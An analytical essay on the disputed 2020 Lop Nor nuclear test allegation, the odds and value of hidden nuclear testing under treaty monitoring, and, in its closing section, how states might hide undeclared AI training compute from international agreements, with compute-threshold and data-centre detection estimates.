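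Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said a seismic station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 UTC. According to Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, he called it "a singular explosion" and said the data did not fit an earthquake or a mine blast. Six days later in Geneva, he was slightly more cautious and called it "a probable explosion", as IBTimes UK reported in *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast as Arms Race Fears*.

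China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. The ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026) quotes the ambassador, Li Song, arguing that the CTBTO had already disproved the charge. On 6 February the CTBTO had said that its network detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged explosion. But it said in the same statement that the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, so its finding does not rule out a smaller or well-muffled one.

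### What the stations recorded

On 17 February the CTBTO reported that the International Monitoring System (IMS) had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at 09:18. It placed them near 40.65°N, 89.22°E and 41.08°N, 89.63°E, and said it could not assess their cause with confidence from these data alone.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned the two events earlier. The most likely reason is that DiNanno had given only a date, whereas Yeaw gave the time to the minute. The organisation's two statements are also compatible, since the first ruled out only events that looked like a nuclear test.

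NORSAR found the signal independently. Its P waves were strong compared with its S waves, as an explosion's would be, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look the same at a single station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Ben Dando, who leads its seismology work, told NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Natural events at least this large are also common, with about 370 a day worldwide at the usual rates.

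### Why one station is not enough

Osugi reports that, according to NORSAR, only the station in Kazakhstan detected the events. This station, at Makanchi, is an array, so analysts can estimate the direction of a source from the order in which waves reach its instruments. They can estimate the distance from the time between the arrival of the P and S waves, which is about 65 seconds for a source 720 kilometres away. At that distance, an error of 5 degrees in direction would shift the estimated location about 60 kilometres sideways, and an error of 5 seconds in the time between the waves would shift it about 55 kilometres nearer or farther. Such errors are easy to make when the S waves barely rise above the noise.

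The CTBTO's coordinates suggest errors of about this size. The two points are 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site. They are about 870 and 880 kilometres from Makanchi, at least 100 kilometres farther than the site is. Because the coordinates rely on only one station, they can't show whether the source was at Lop Nor.

A larger earthquake in the region 80 minutes later shows how much difference more stations make. The European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC) used 17 stations to locate it, and the 95 percent error ellipse still extended up to 22 kilometres from its centre. Most of the stations were on one side of the earthquake, which left a 226-degree arc around it with no stations.

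Identifying the cause from one station is harder still. An earthquake sends out strong S waves in some directions and weak ones in others, so a station where they are weak may record something that looks like an explosion. Stations all around the source would reveal the pattern. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared recordings of that magnitude 4.8 earthquake from across central Asia and found that they resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. But that earthquake's waves were about 110 times larger than those of a magnitude 2.75 event.

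Chinese stations would have been much closer to Lop Nor. According to *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (Ford, 2026), the State Department complained in its 2020 compliance report that China had often blocked data from its IMS stations. Nobody has said publicly whether those stations were sending data on 22 June.

### What the second event could mean

According to *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (*Science*, 2026), such a pair could be an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, or two earthquakes. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, treats the collapse as a fact and says that the signals match neither natural earthquakes nor typical mine blasts. NORSAR's analysis does not support that much confidence.

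The two events were probably related and probably came from the same place. Kitov found about ten small events a day in a region roughly 750 kilometres across. At that rate, the chance of an unrelated event following within 12 seconds is about 1 in 700. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events 59 kilometres apart, which would rule out a cavity collapse if the coordinates were exact, but most of that distance is probably location error. The events could still be an earthquake and its aftershock, two chemical blasts, or an explosion and a collapse.

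The collapse theory also fits poorly with strong decoupling, which requires the cavity wall to stay elastic. If the roof fell in after 12 seconds, the rock was probably already weak or the explosion had damaged it. Damage would have made the decoupling less effective, so a smaller explosion could have produced the same signal.

Analysts could test for a collapse by checking whether the ground first moved inwards. At Makanchi, however, the second event's P waves arrived while the first event's were still fading. The S waves also overlapped, which makes it harder to measure a reliable ratio of P to S waves for either event.

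### From magnitude 2.75 to a yield

The standard magnitude formula, turned round, gives the yield Y in kilotons:

Y = 10^((mb + log₁₀ D − c)/s)

Here c is the constant for the region, s is the slope and D is the decoupling factor, which is 1 for a coupled explosion. With the Semipalatinsk constant of 4.45 and a slope of 0.75, a coupled explosion of magnitude 2.75 has a yield of 10^(−1.70/0.75) kilotons, or about 5 tonnes. Other assumptions give very different results:

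| Constant and slope | Coupled | D = 10 | D = 25 | D = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk (4.45), 0.75 | 5 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 1.6 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk (4.45), 1.0 | 20 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 500 tonnes | 1.4 kilotons |
| Nevada (4.05), 0.75 | 18 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 1.3 kilotons | 5.3 kilotons |
| Nevada (4.05), 1.0 | 50 tonnes | 500 tonnes | 1.3 kilotons | 3.5 kilotons |

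Switching between slopes of 0.75 and 1.0 changes the estimated yield of a coupled explosion about three- or fourfold. The slope matters much less for a decoupled explosion, because most of those estimates are close to 1 kiloton, where the two slopes give the same answer. The decoupling factor matters more, since raising it from 10 to 70 increases the estimate 7-fold with a slope of 1.0 and 13-fold with a slope of 0.75. The magnitude is also uncertain, and an error of 0.3 units, which is quite possible with one station, would change the estimate by at least a factor of two.

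The published estimates for a coupled explosion fall within the table's range or close to it. Ford reports that Yeaw estimated 10 tons for a nuclear explosion in hard rock, or 5 tons for a chemical one. Osugi quotes a NORSAR range of 3 to 15 tonnes. Dando had earlier given NPR an estimate of "tens of tons", with hundreds of tons or even a kiloton possible in a large cavity.

The highest decoupling factor, 70, comes from a salt dome and is unlikely to apply at Lop Nor. Leith's survey found no thick salt there, and Liang notes that China tested in granite and other rock, though Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) call the site suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. For rock other than salt, Liang cites the National Research Council's range of 20 to 40, which gives yields of about 300 to 800 tonnes with the Semipalatinsk constant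 and 1 to 2.5 kilotons with Nevada's.

SWP gets a lower result, 200 to 400 tons, by multiplying Yeaw's 10 tons by 20 and 40. This is valid only if amplitude is proportional to yield, a slope of 1.0. Yeaw appears to have used a slope of 0.75, because getting 10 tons with a slope of 1.0 would require a constant of 4.75, well above any the council uses. With a slope of 0.75, the same factors give about 540 tons to 1.4 kilotons.

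These calculations don't show that anyone used a cavity, because a coupled explosion of 10 tonnes and a decoupled one of 500 tonnes can have the same magnitude. SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons points to a nuclear explosion, because permitted weapons experiments are less powerful. That argument is circular, since the yield is that high only if the explosion was decoupled. Christopher Wright, who had argued for a nuclear explanation of the 1979 Vela flash, told *Science* that a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the 2020 signal.

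### Satellite images and a search for hidden events

At the larger granite radius, a cavity to decouple a 400-tonne explosion would have a volume of about 26,000 cubic metres, and digging it would mean removing about 3,500 truckloads of rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. This is only weak evidence against a test, because workers could have finished digging before March or used another part of the site.

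Later images show that China has been expanding Lop Nor, with three new tunnels and 30-metre-tall rigs for drilling shafts, according to Science. The imagery analyst Renny Babiarz thinks two shafts dug in recent years are "most likely" for tests with a nuclear yield. This evidence fits DiNanno's claim about preparations, but it doesn't show what happened in June 2020.

Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist at Middlebury College, told NPR that he had found no sign of an explosion near the site in public seismic data for that day. Kitov searched IMS data for 21 to 23 June using waveform cross-correlation, with 76 earlier events as templates. He found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Only one of the 30, the earthquake 80 minutes after the alleged test, was in the organisation's reviewed bulletin.

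Kitov's search is also inconclusive. He did not know the alleged time, so he looked only at the overall pattern of events, most of which he attributed to industry. No analyst had reviewed his automatic results. The method works best when the template comes from an event within a few kilometres of the new one. His templates came from a catalogue that begins in 2003, seven years after China's last declared test, so he had no recording of a known nuclear explosion at Lop Nor to match.

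### The case for secret evidence

The American government may know more than it has published. Ford, who oversaw DiNanno's work in the first Trump administration, finds the accusation "highly credible". He argues that officials could not have learned from seismic data alone about preparations for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He also points out that the 2020 compliance report raised concerns about excavation and explosive containment chambers at Lop Nor, and had a classified annex with more information.

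Ford is probably right that the claim about preparations came from other intelligence. But officials drafted the 2020 report before 22 June, so its annex cannot contain evidence about that day. The State Department's April 2025 report still did not mention such Chinese tests, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The department may have kept the information secret, or analysts may have reached their conclusion later. Yeaw said he had looked at other data, but would not tell NPR whether the government had anything beyond the seismic readings.

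China also has a motive to test, since it declared only 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and is expanding its arsenal. This makes a test more plausible, but analysts can give motive too much weight. In 1997, activity at Novaya Zemlya led American officials to mistake an earthquake for a test.

### How Washington has used the charge

DiNanno raised the accusation while explaining President Trump's October 2025 order to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Yeaw said the United States would not remain at "an intolerable disadvantage", Cadell reported in *U.S. offers more details on claim China conducted secret nuclear weapons test*. On 24 March, DiNanno told a Senate committee that officials were still working out how to carry out the order and that any test would be underground, according to Weitz in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*.

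The United States was also using the declassified data to push China and Russia towards arms control talks, according to *U.S. Cites "Evidence of Underground Nuclear Explosion at China's Lop Nur* (2026), a Financial News report citing the Associated Press. China has refused three-way negotiations because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

Analysts disagree about how the United States should respond. Ford supports small American tests with a nuclear yield. SWP and the CSIS team oppose a return to full-scale testing, because China would learn more from new tests than the United States would. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that if the administration insists on testing, the nuclear powers could agree to allow monitored tests below perhaps 500 tons.

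The accusation has since grown broader. UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban* cites a March report in *The Washington Post* that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very-low-yield tests. In August SWP still called the evidence inconclusive, though it urged Germany to take the charge seriously. On 30 September the US government linked its chemical explosion in Nevada to the accusation, but that experiment can only help analysts interpret signals from decoupled explosions. As of December 2026, the government appears to have published no further evidence about the June 2020 event.

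### What evidence would settle it

The most useful evidence may already exist in China. Its earthquake administration runs a large network of seismometers, and the seismologist Paul Richards told *Science* that Chinese scientists surely have relevant recordings. Recordings from several nearby stations could pin down the location and show whether the ground first moved outwards in every direction, as in an explosion. A depth of more than 10 kilometres would rule out a test. China could release these recordings without letting in inspectors, and if the event was an earthquake, they would probably show that.

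To prove that an explosion was nuclear, the United States would need radioactive debris or convincing intelligence. If US Constant Phoenix sampling aircraft caught xenon in the days after 22 June, that would be strong evidence. Intercepted conversations among weapon scientists, or photographs of a containment vessel before its installation, could also support the charge. Officials have not said whether they have any such evidence.

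An inspection today would be too late to detect the usual gases. About 67 half-lives of argon-37 have passed since June 2020, so none from the explosion would remain. Inspectors could still look for the cavity by measuring changes in gravity or electrical resistance, or by sending vibrations through the ground. They would then have to drill into it and find long-lived fission products, because a chemical experiment could leave a similar cavity.

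They would also need to know where to look. If they searched the largest area the treaty allows, in a circle centred on either of the CTBTO's two points, they would miss both the other point and the test site. Weitz suggests China could invite an international team, although he thinks this unlikely. Even then, the United States would probably have to say which tunnel it suspected, and so reveal some of the intelligence it has kept secret.

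## How likely a hidden test is to succeed and how much it would matter

Three American expert reviews have tried to answer whether a state planning a hidden nuclear test could expect to get away with it. That question is easier than whether China hid a test in June 2020, which may never be known outside a few governments. Each review had to combine separate findings about cavities, gas and seismic stations into one judgement about the largest test a state could hope to hide.

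### Three expert reviews

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) found no credible way for the Soviet Union to hide a test above 10 kilotons, because nobody could secretly build a cavity strong enough to muffle the explosion, and stations would probably detect even a muffled one. Between about 1 and 10 kilotons, a test might be hidden in a salt cavity unless the treaty placed seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and restricted large chemical blasts. Most experts thought that, with those provisions, a network could monitor tests down to about 5 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, stations might detect a muffled test, but there was no convincing evidence that analysts could identify it as nuclear.

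Experts' estimates of the lowest yield that a network could reliably monitor ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. OTA found that they disagreed about one seismological question, how useful high-frequency signals would be, and about two questions outside seismology, what the Soviet Union would accept in a treaty and how much confidence the United States needed.

The National Academy of Sciences reexamined the problem in 2002 with a panel that included three former directors of American weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. Stations could detect a coupled explosion of 100 tonnes, so a decoupling factor of 70 would in theory hide 7 kilotons. The panel rejected that figure because it accounted for only one of the tester's problems. It concluded that nobody could reliably hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons,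 and that only states with long experience of nuclear explosions could expect to hide even a test of that size. Tests of 20 or 50 kilotons, which some people had claimed a cavity could hide, would look like coupled explosions of about 290 and 710 tonnes even with a factor of 70, well above the detection threshold.

In 2012 the National Research Council estimated how large a test could be with only a 10 percent chance of being detected. This limit is more useful to a cautious tester than the one monitors usually quote, which is the yield they would detect 90 percent of the time. In Asia, Europe and North Africa, going from a 90 to a 10 percent chance of detection lowers the magnitude from 3.4 to 3.0 and the yield of a coupled test from 90 tonnes to about 35. Full decoupling would raise the 35-tonne limit to about 2.5 kilotons in salt, or 0.7 to 1.4 kilotons in hard rock. Where regional stations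 are also used, the limits fall to about 0.4 kilotons in salt and 0.1 to 0.2 in hard rock.

The council warned that these figures were for comparison only, because nobody has achieved a factor of 70 with an explosion as large as a kiloton. It concluded that a tester in most of the northern hemisphere would have to stay below 1 kiloton to keep the risk of detection to 10 percent. At Novaya Zemlya the limit was 200 tonnes at most. The council's seismology subcommittee thought a careful tester in hard rock should count on a factor of only 10 to 20, and so should not attempt more than 500 tonnes. Like the academy, the council thought Russia and China were the most capable of hiding a test.

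The estimates fell from about 5 kilotons in 1988 to 1 or 2 in 2002 and about 1 in 2012. The last two are not independent, because the government requested the 2012 review as an update of the 2002 one, as Corden explains in a history of the two reviews.

### Succeeding at every step

The academy reached its lower figure by listing ten questions a tester would have to answer, from whether the country has suitable rock to whether everyone involved will keep quiet. They come down to roughly six tasks: predict the device's yield, build the cavity, muffle the seismic signal, contain the gas, avoid satellites and other sensors, and keep people silent. If a tester has a 90 percent chance of success at each, and the chances are independent, the chance of succeeding at all six is

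0.9⁶ = 0.53

The tester would need a 98.3 percent chance of success at each step to have a 90 percent chance overall. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but the calculation shows how quickly small risks add up, especially over several tests.

| Chance of success at each step | All six steps, one test | All six steps, three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 15% |
| 95% | 74% | 40% |
| 98% | 89% | 70% |
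| 99% | 94% | 83% |

Predicting the signal accurately enough is hard because the chance of detection rises from 10 to 90 percent over only 0.4 magnitude units, a factor of 2.5 in amplitude. A device 2.5 times more powerful than planned would raise the chance of detection from 10 to 90 percent, and so would a decoupling factor of 28 instead of 70. In hard rock, a tester might plan on a decoupling factor of 40 and get 20. If the chance of detection rises smoothly between the council's 10 and 90 percent points, that mistake alone would raise it from 10 to about 75 percent.

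A tester could work up to the planned yield through a series of smaller explosions, which the National Academy of Sciences calls "creep up" tests. Each would use scarce plutonium or uranium and give monitors another chance to detect the testing.

### Are the steps independent?

The 53 percent figure assumes that the six steps succeed or fail independently. Without that assumption, the overall chance of success could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. It would be 90 percent if the steps always succeeded or failed together. It would be 40 percent if no test ever failed at more than one step, because the six 10 percent risks would then add up to a 60 percent chance of failure.

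Differences in skill raise the overall chance of success, because a state that understands containment probably also knows how to predict a yield. Suppose half of all testers have a 98 percent chance of success at each step and the other half have an 82 percent chance. The average is still 90 percent, but the skilled group would succeed at every step 89 percent of the time and the unskilled group 30 percent. A single figure for all states would therefore be too low for skilled states and too high for unskilled ones.

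Improving the odds at one step can also worsen them at another. A long chamber is easier to dig than a sphere but exposes more cracked rock to the gas. More measuring equipment makes the test more useful but gives satellites more to detect. Not every failure exposes the tester, though. If a cavity starts to crumble during construction, the tester can abandon it before detonating anything.

Preparations can reveal a planned test before any explosion. In 1977 the Soviet Union warned the United States of apparent preparations for a South African test in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence had missed them, according to the National Academy of Sciences, and the warning led to action that stopped further activity there. A tester may therefore have to deceive several countries' intelligence services, not just the best one.

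The chance of hiding every test falls as the number of tests rises. The National Research Council calculates that a tester with a 90 percent chance of hiding one explosion has an 81 percent chance of hiding two and a 73 percent chance of hiding three. These figures also assume independence, in this case between tests.

OTA made the same assumption in a dispute over the 150-kiloton limit. The Defense Department had told the Senate that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really be 300. OTA replied that a 300-kiloton test had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and that the chance of this happening every time was 1 in 1,600 for two tests and 1 in 64,000 for three. Multiplying the chances this way is correct only if the errors are random. Elsewhere in its study, OTA said most of the uncertainty was systematic because nobody had calibrated the Soviet test site. A systematic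 error would shift all three measurements in the same direction, so the chance of all three measuring 150 or less was far higher than 1 in 64,000.

The same reasoning can favour someone hiding small tests. If a cavity works well and the nearest stations are poorly placed, the second test may be almost as likely to go undetected as the first. But the tester could not be sure of this just because nobody had complained, since a government that detects a test may keep quiet to protect its sources.

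### The case that a skilled state could succeed

Some analysts think the official reviews underrate the threat. According to the National Research Council, Turnbull, Leith and others proposed that large cavities could hide tests well above 1 kiloton, although Turnbull accepted that the method was impractical above 10 kilotons. The council's seismology subcommittee replied that the countries that worried the United States could not credibly hide tests of 1 to 10 kilotons. That reply depends heavily on the problems of digging and containment, which an experienced state is best placed to solve.

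The Soviet record gives some support to sceptics of monitoring. After the Soviet Union broke up, seismologists gained access to Central Asian archives and found 26 nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk that they had missed for years while relying on distant stations. Most were below a kiloton. Regional stations would make such tests harder to miss today.

Secret experiments have also been useful. During the 1958–61 testing moratorium, the United States carried out 46 "hydronuclear" experiments, which use so little fissile material that they release almost no nuclear energy. President Eisenhower authorised them in secret and ruled that they were not weapon tests. They helped to fix safety problems in weapons already in production. The largest released less energy than a hundredth of a pound of TNT, and keeping experiments that small secret depends almost entirely on the people involved not talking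 about them.

A state may also need only one explosion. The National Research Council acknowledges that a single test could settle a problem with an existing warhead or confirm that a first device works, and that a government might take the risk. The German institute SWP argues that China has particularly strong reasons to take such risks because it needs data to check its computer models.

Even a tester who is detected may escape punishment. The National Academy of Sciences acknowledges that if a state said the explosion was a chemical blast in a mine, other states might struggle to get support for an inspection. Neither the 1979 flash nor the 2020 Lop Nor event has led to an agreed finding against anyone.

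OTA compared the decision to cheat with crossing a frozen river. Whether thin ice deters someone depends on how deep the water is and what lies on the other side. In simple terms, cheating is worthwhile if

G > (1 − p) × q × L

where G is the value of the test, p is the chance of escaping detection, q is the chance that detection leads to a penalty, and L is the cost of that penalty. The tester keeps the test data even if caught, so G does not depend on escaping.

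If the chance of escape, p, is 53 percent and detection always leads to a penalty, the test must be worth at least 47 percent of the harm the penalty would do to the tester. If only one detection in five leads to a penalty, that threshold falls to 9 percent, the same as if penalties were certain but the chance of escape were 91 percent. Weak enforcement can therefore undo much of what good monitoring achieves.

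### What a hidden test would be worth

The value of a test depends on its yield and on what the tester already knows. The table below simplifies the council's 2012 assessment. A safety test checks that an accidental detonation of a weapon's conventional explosive would not set off a significant nuclear explosion. A boosted weapon uses a small amount of fusion to release more energy from its fission fuel, and a thermonuclear weapon gets much of its power from fusion.

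| Yield | Experienced nuclear state | New nuclear state | Chance of hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 tonne | Safety tests; some questions about existing weapons | Experience with weapons physics | Likely to remain undetected |
| 1–100 tonnes | Some new low-yield weapons | Safety tests; work on simple designs | Depends strongly on location |
| 100 tonnes–1 kiloton | Checks on computer models; small, compact weapons | Modest improvements to fission weapons | Likely to be detected unless the tester uses evasion |
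| 1–10 kilotons | Boosted and some low-yield thermonuclear weapons | First steps towards the same weapons | Unlikely to stay hidden |
| Above 10 kilotons | New strategic weapons | Eventually, full thermonuclear weapons | Cannot stay hidden |

The National Academy of Sciences made a similar comparison and concluded that hidden testing would reduce the treaty's benefit to the United States very little. States with enough skill to hide a test already have advanced weapons, so they would gain little that could increase the threat to the United States. New nuclear states have more to learn from testing but are less able to hide it.

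The argument is strong for a new nuclear state. Such a state can build a simple, heavy bomb without testing at all. The United States had never tested the design it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six weapons of the same general type without a nuclear test. Without testing, however, a new state cannot easily build a light, efficient weapon that fits on a missile. The academy believed that the biggest reductions in weight would take repeated tests well above a kiloton. Hiding a few explosions of 100 tonnes would not bring a new state much closer to such a weapon.

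The argument is weaker for experienced states, because it bases the value of a hidden test mainly on the threat to the United States. The academy accepted that Russia could use hidden tests to develop battlefield weapons with yields of 10 to 100 tonnes. The council pointed out that these weapons could threaten American allies, though it saw no need for the United States to respond by testing. That conclusion might not reassure allies near Russia, such as Poland and Estonia.

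The academy's 2002 judgement about China is also dated, because China then had about 20 intercontinental missiles. SWP now puts the Chinese arsenal at 600 warheads and suggests that secret tests could help China develop weapons below a kiloton for a war over Taiwan. Even so, a state would still need several multi-kiloton tests before it could rely on a new strategic weapon with a design outside its previous experience, as the council concluded in 2012.

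The academy suggested that if Russia lost confidence in its weapons, a few secret tests to check them might threaten the United States less than building many more weapons would. It did not excuse such tests, which would still violate the treaty and weaken other states' trust in it.

### How evasion arguments shaped policy

The first response to the decoupling theory was a proposal to leave small underground tests out of the ban. In February 1960 the United States suggested banning only those underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude above 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted the idea in March on condition that both sides also suspend smaller tests.

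A threshold based on magnitude limited the seismic signal rather than the yield, so a muffled explosion of any yield could be legal. By the National Research Council's formula for small explosions in hard rock, a 20-kiloton test in a cavity with a decoupling factor of 70 would have a magnitude of only about 3.9.

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete test ban but disagreed about how many inspections to allow each year. Khrushchev offered three and Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). More inspections would have reassured the Americans but given them more chances to spy.

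Neither number of inspections, seven or three, came from a technical calculation. Suppose that monitors could not explain 70 seismic events a year, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors chose events at random. Seven inspections would have had a 42 percent chance of visiting at least one test site, and three would have had a 20 percent chance. The difference matters, but no scientific rule sets how high the chance must be. A test that stations failed to detect would not have been among the 70 events. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so agreeing on five inspections might not have produced a treaty. The treaty they signed that year left underground testing legal.

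The standard for adequate verification also changed during the argument over the 150-kiloton limit. In 1974 American officials accepted that seismologists might misjudge a yield by a factor of two. By the late 1980s the government wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, a new system that measured an explosion through a cable in a nearby hole. OTA observed that the definition of adequate seemed to follow the capabilities of whichever system officials preferred. Despite the stricter standard, the Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, after negotiators added detailed verification rules. The vote ended what van der Vink and Paine call a nearly decade-long debate.

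On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the comprehensive ban, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, far short of the two-thirds majority needed. SWP lists among the reasons doubts about verifying Russian and Chinese compliance and concern about keeping American weapons reliable without testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* reports that supporters thought any hidden tests would be too small to matter, while opponents saw many opportunities for evasion and feared it would put the United States at a serious disadvantage.

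The Senate spent little time examining how likely a hidden test was to succeed or how much it would matter. According to the Federation of American Scientists, General John Gordon, the CIA's deputy director, was the only witness who dealt specifically with verification, and he testified in secret. The physicist Sidney Drell told senators that the treaty "can be effectively verified", but many had already made up their minds. Congress had also abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which might have given them a technical assessment. The physicist David Hafemeister had concluded from earlier treaties that presenting technical issues early makes them less political by the time of a vote. The National Academy of Sciences published its review nearly three years after the Senate voted on the test ban.

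### Useful criticism or an impossible standard

The evasion scenarios were useful for finding weaknesses in monitoring. They showed negotiators why they needed stations inside large countries, information about chemical explosions, and a right to inspect. OTA used them to propose a gradual approach in which countries would first ban tests above 10 kilotons, build a network designed to monitor much smaller ones, and then lower the limit as the network proved effective.

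The same scenarios could also justify rejecting any ban. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* called a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology could rule out very small tests. That is true if verification means certainty, however good monitoring becomes. OTA set a more practical standard, that a treaty is worth having if its benefits outweigh the harm undetected tests could do.

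Daley points out that decoupling was a real problem that both sides could use selectively. Opponents of a ban assumed favourable rock and perfect containment, while supporters stressed how hard the work would be. Better experiments could have narrowed this disagreement. American officials treated large hidden tests as a serious objection to a treaty for more than 30 years, yet the United States never carried out a decoupled nuclear test of a kiloton or more before testing stopped in the 1990s. The National Research Council found this surprising and reported that such experiments had not been considered important enough to fund except at very small yields.

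## Hiding undeclared AI training compute

Training an AI model takes a huge amount of arithmetic to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The largest training runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some researchers want governments to agree to limit such training, but a state that signed an agreement could still try to train a model in secret. As with nuclear tests, monitors would need to know how large a violation a state could hide. They would have much less evidence for AI, because nobody has published a counterpart to the Cowboy or Sterling experiments.

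### What monitors would have to find

"Undeclared compute" means AI chips that a party to an agreement has not reported and that nobody monitors. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe two ways a state could violate an agreement. It could run a data centre that breaks the rules, or use a permitted data centre for a forbidden training run. Data centres are harder to check if nobody has reported them.

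Such chips would matter under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence, pause the development of the most advanced AI in 2035, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited clusters. A large enough hidden cluster would let one side continue development while the other paused.

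Most of the numerical limits are compute thresholds, which restrict either the total operations in a training run or the size of a chip cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numerical limits. The strictest, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵. Aguirre, like Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence from 10²⁵ and ban runs above 10²⁷, which is 1,000 times the draft treaty's ban threshold.

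Analysts measure clusters in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 percent of that rate. A cluster of 10,000 then performs

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

At that speed, 10²⁴ operations take 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

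| Operations | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year | Proposed rules at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.9 days | 80 | Scher and colleagues: ban |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 800 | Al Ramiah and colleagues: ban; Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: licence |
| 10²⁶ | 290 days | 8,000 | Banned under the two stricter proposals; needs a licence under the others |
| 10²⁷ | 7.9 years | 80,000 | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre: ban |

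The third column gives the smallest cluster that monitors would have to find if a violator were willing to wait a year. Monitors could ignore anything much smaller than 80,000 chips if the ban were set at 10²⁷ operations, but would have to find clusters of 80 if it were set at 10²⁴. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further and requires monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

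### The signs of a large computing site

Large data centres are easy to spot. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, a public catalogue from an American research group, covered 75 sites in August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations stand out in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so analysts can estimate a site's power from the size and number of its chillers and cooling towers. Even low-resolution images show when workers clear the land, often many months before the site is finished.

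These signs fade as the site gets smaller. The table below summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of sites that nobody is trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of only 2,000 m² | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
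| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors could find most unconcealed sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly with satellites. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin, coming from a single image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results fit a limit of 4 megawatts equally well. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

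The limit could also be too optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a large country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports a warning from Epoch AI that public sources may not mention some obscure sites below 100 megawatts, which is ten times the supposed limit. However, Epoch relies on public information, and a government would not have to.

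Newer chips will also fit more computing power into each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts for its computers, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 in 2028. If the satellites' detection limit stays the same in megawatts, the largest cluster they might miss will nearly triple in computing power.

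Deliberate concealment makes all of this less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. This is a judgement, since nobody has published a test of monitoring against a hidden site.

### Shielded buildings and ordinary industrial loads

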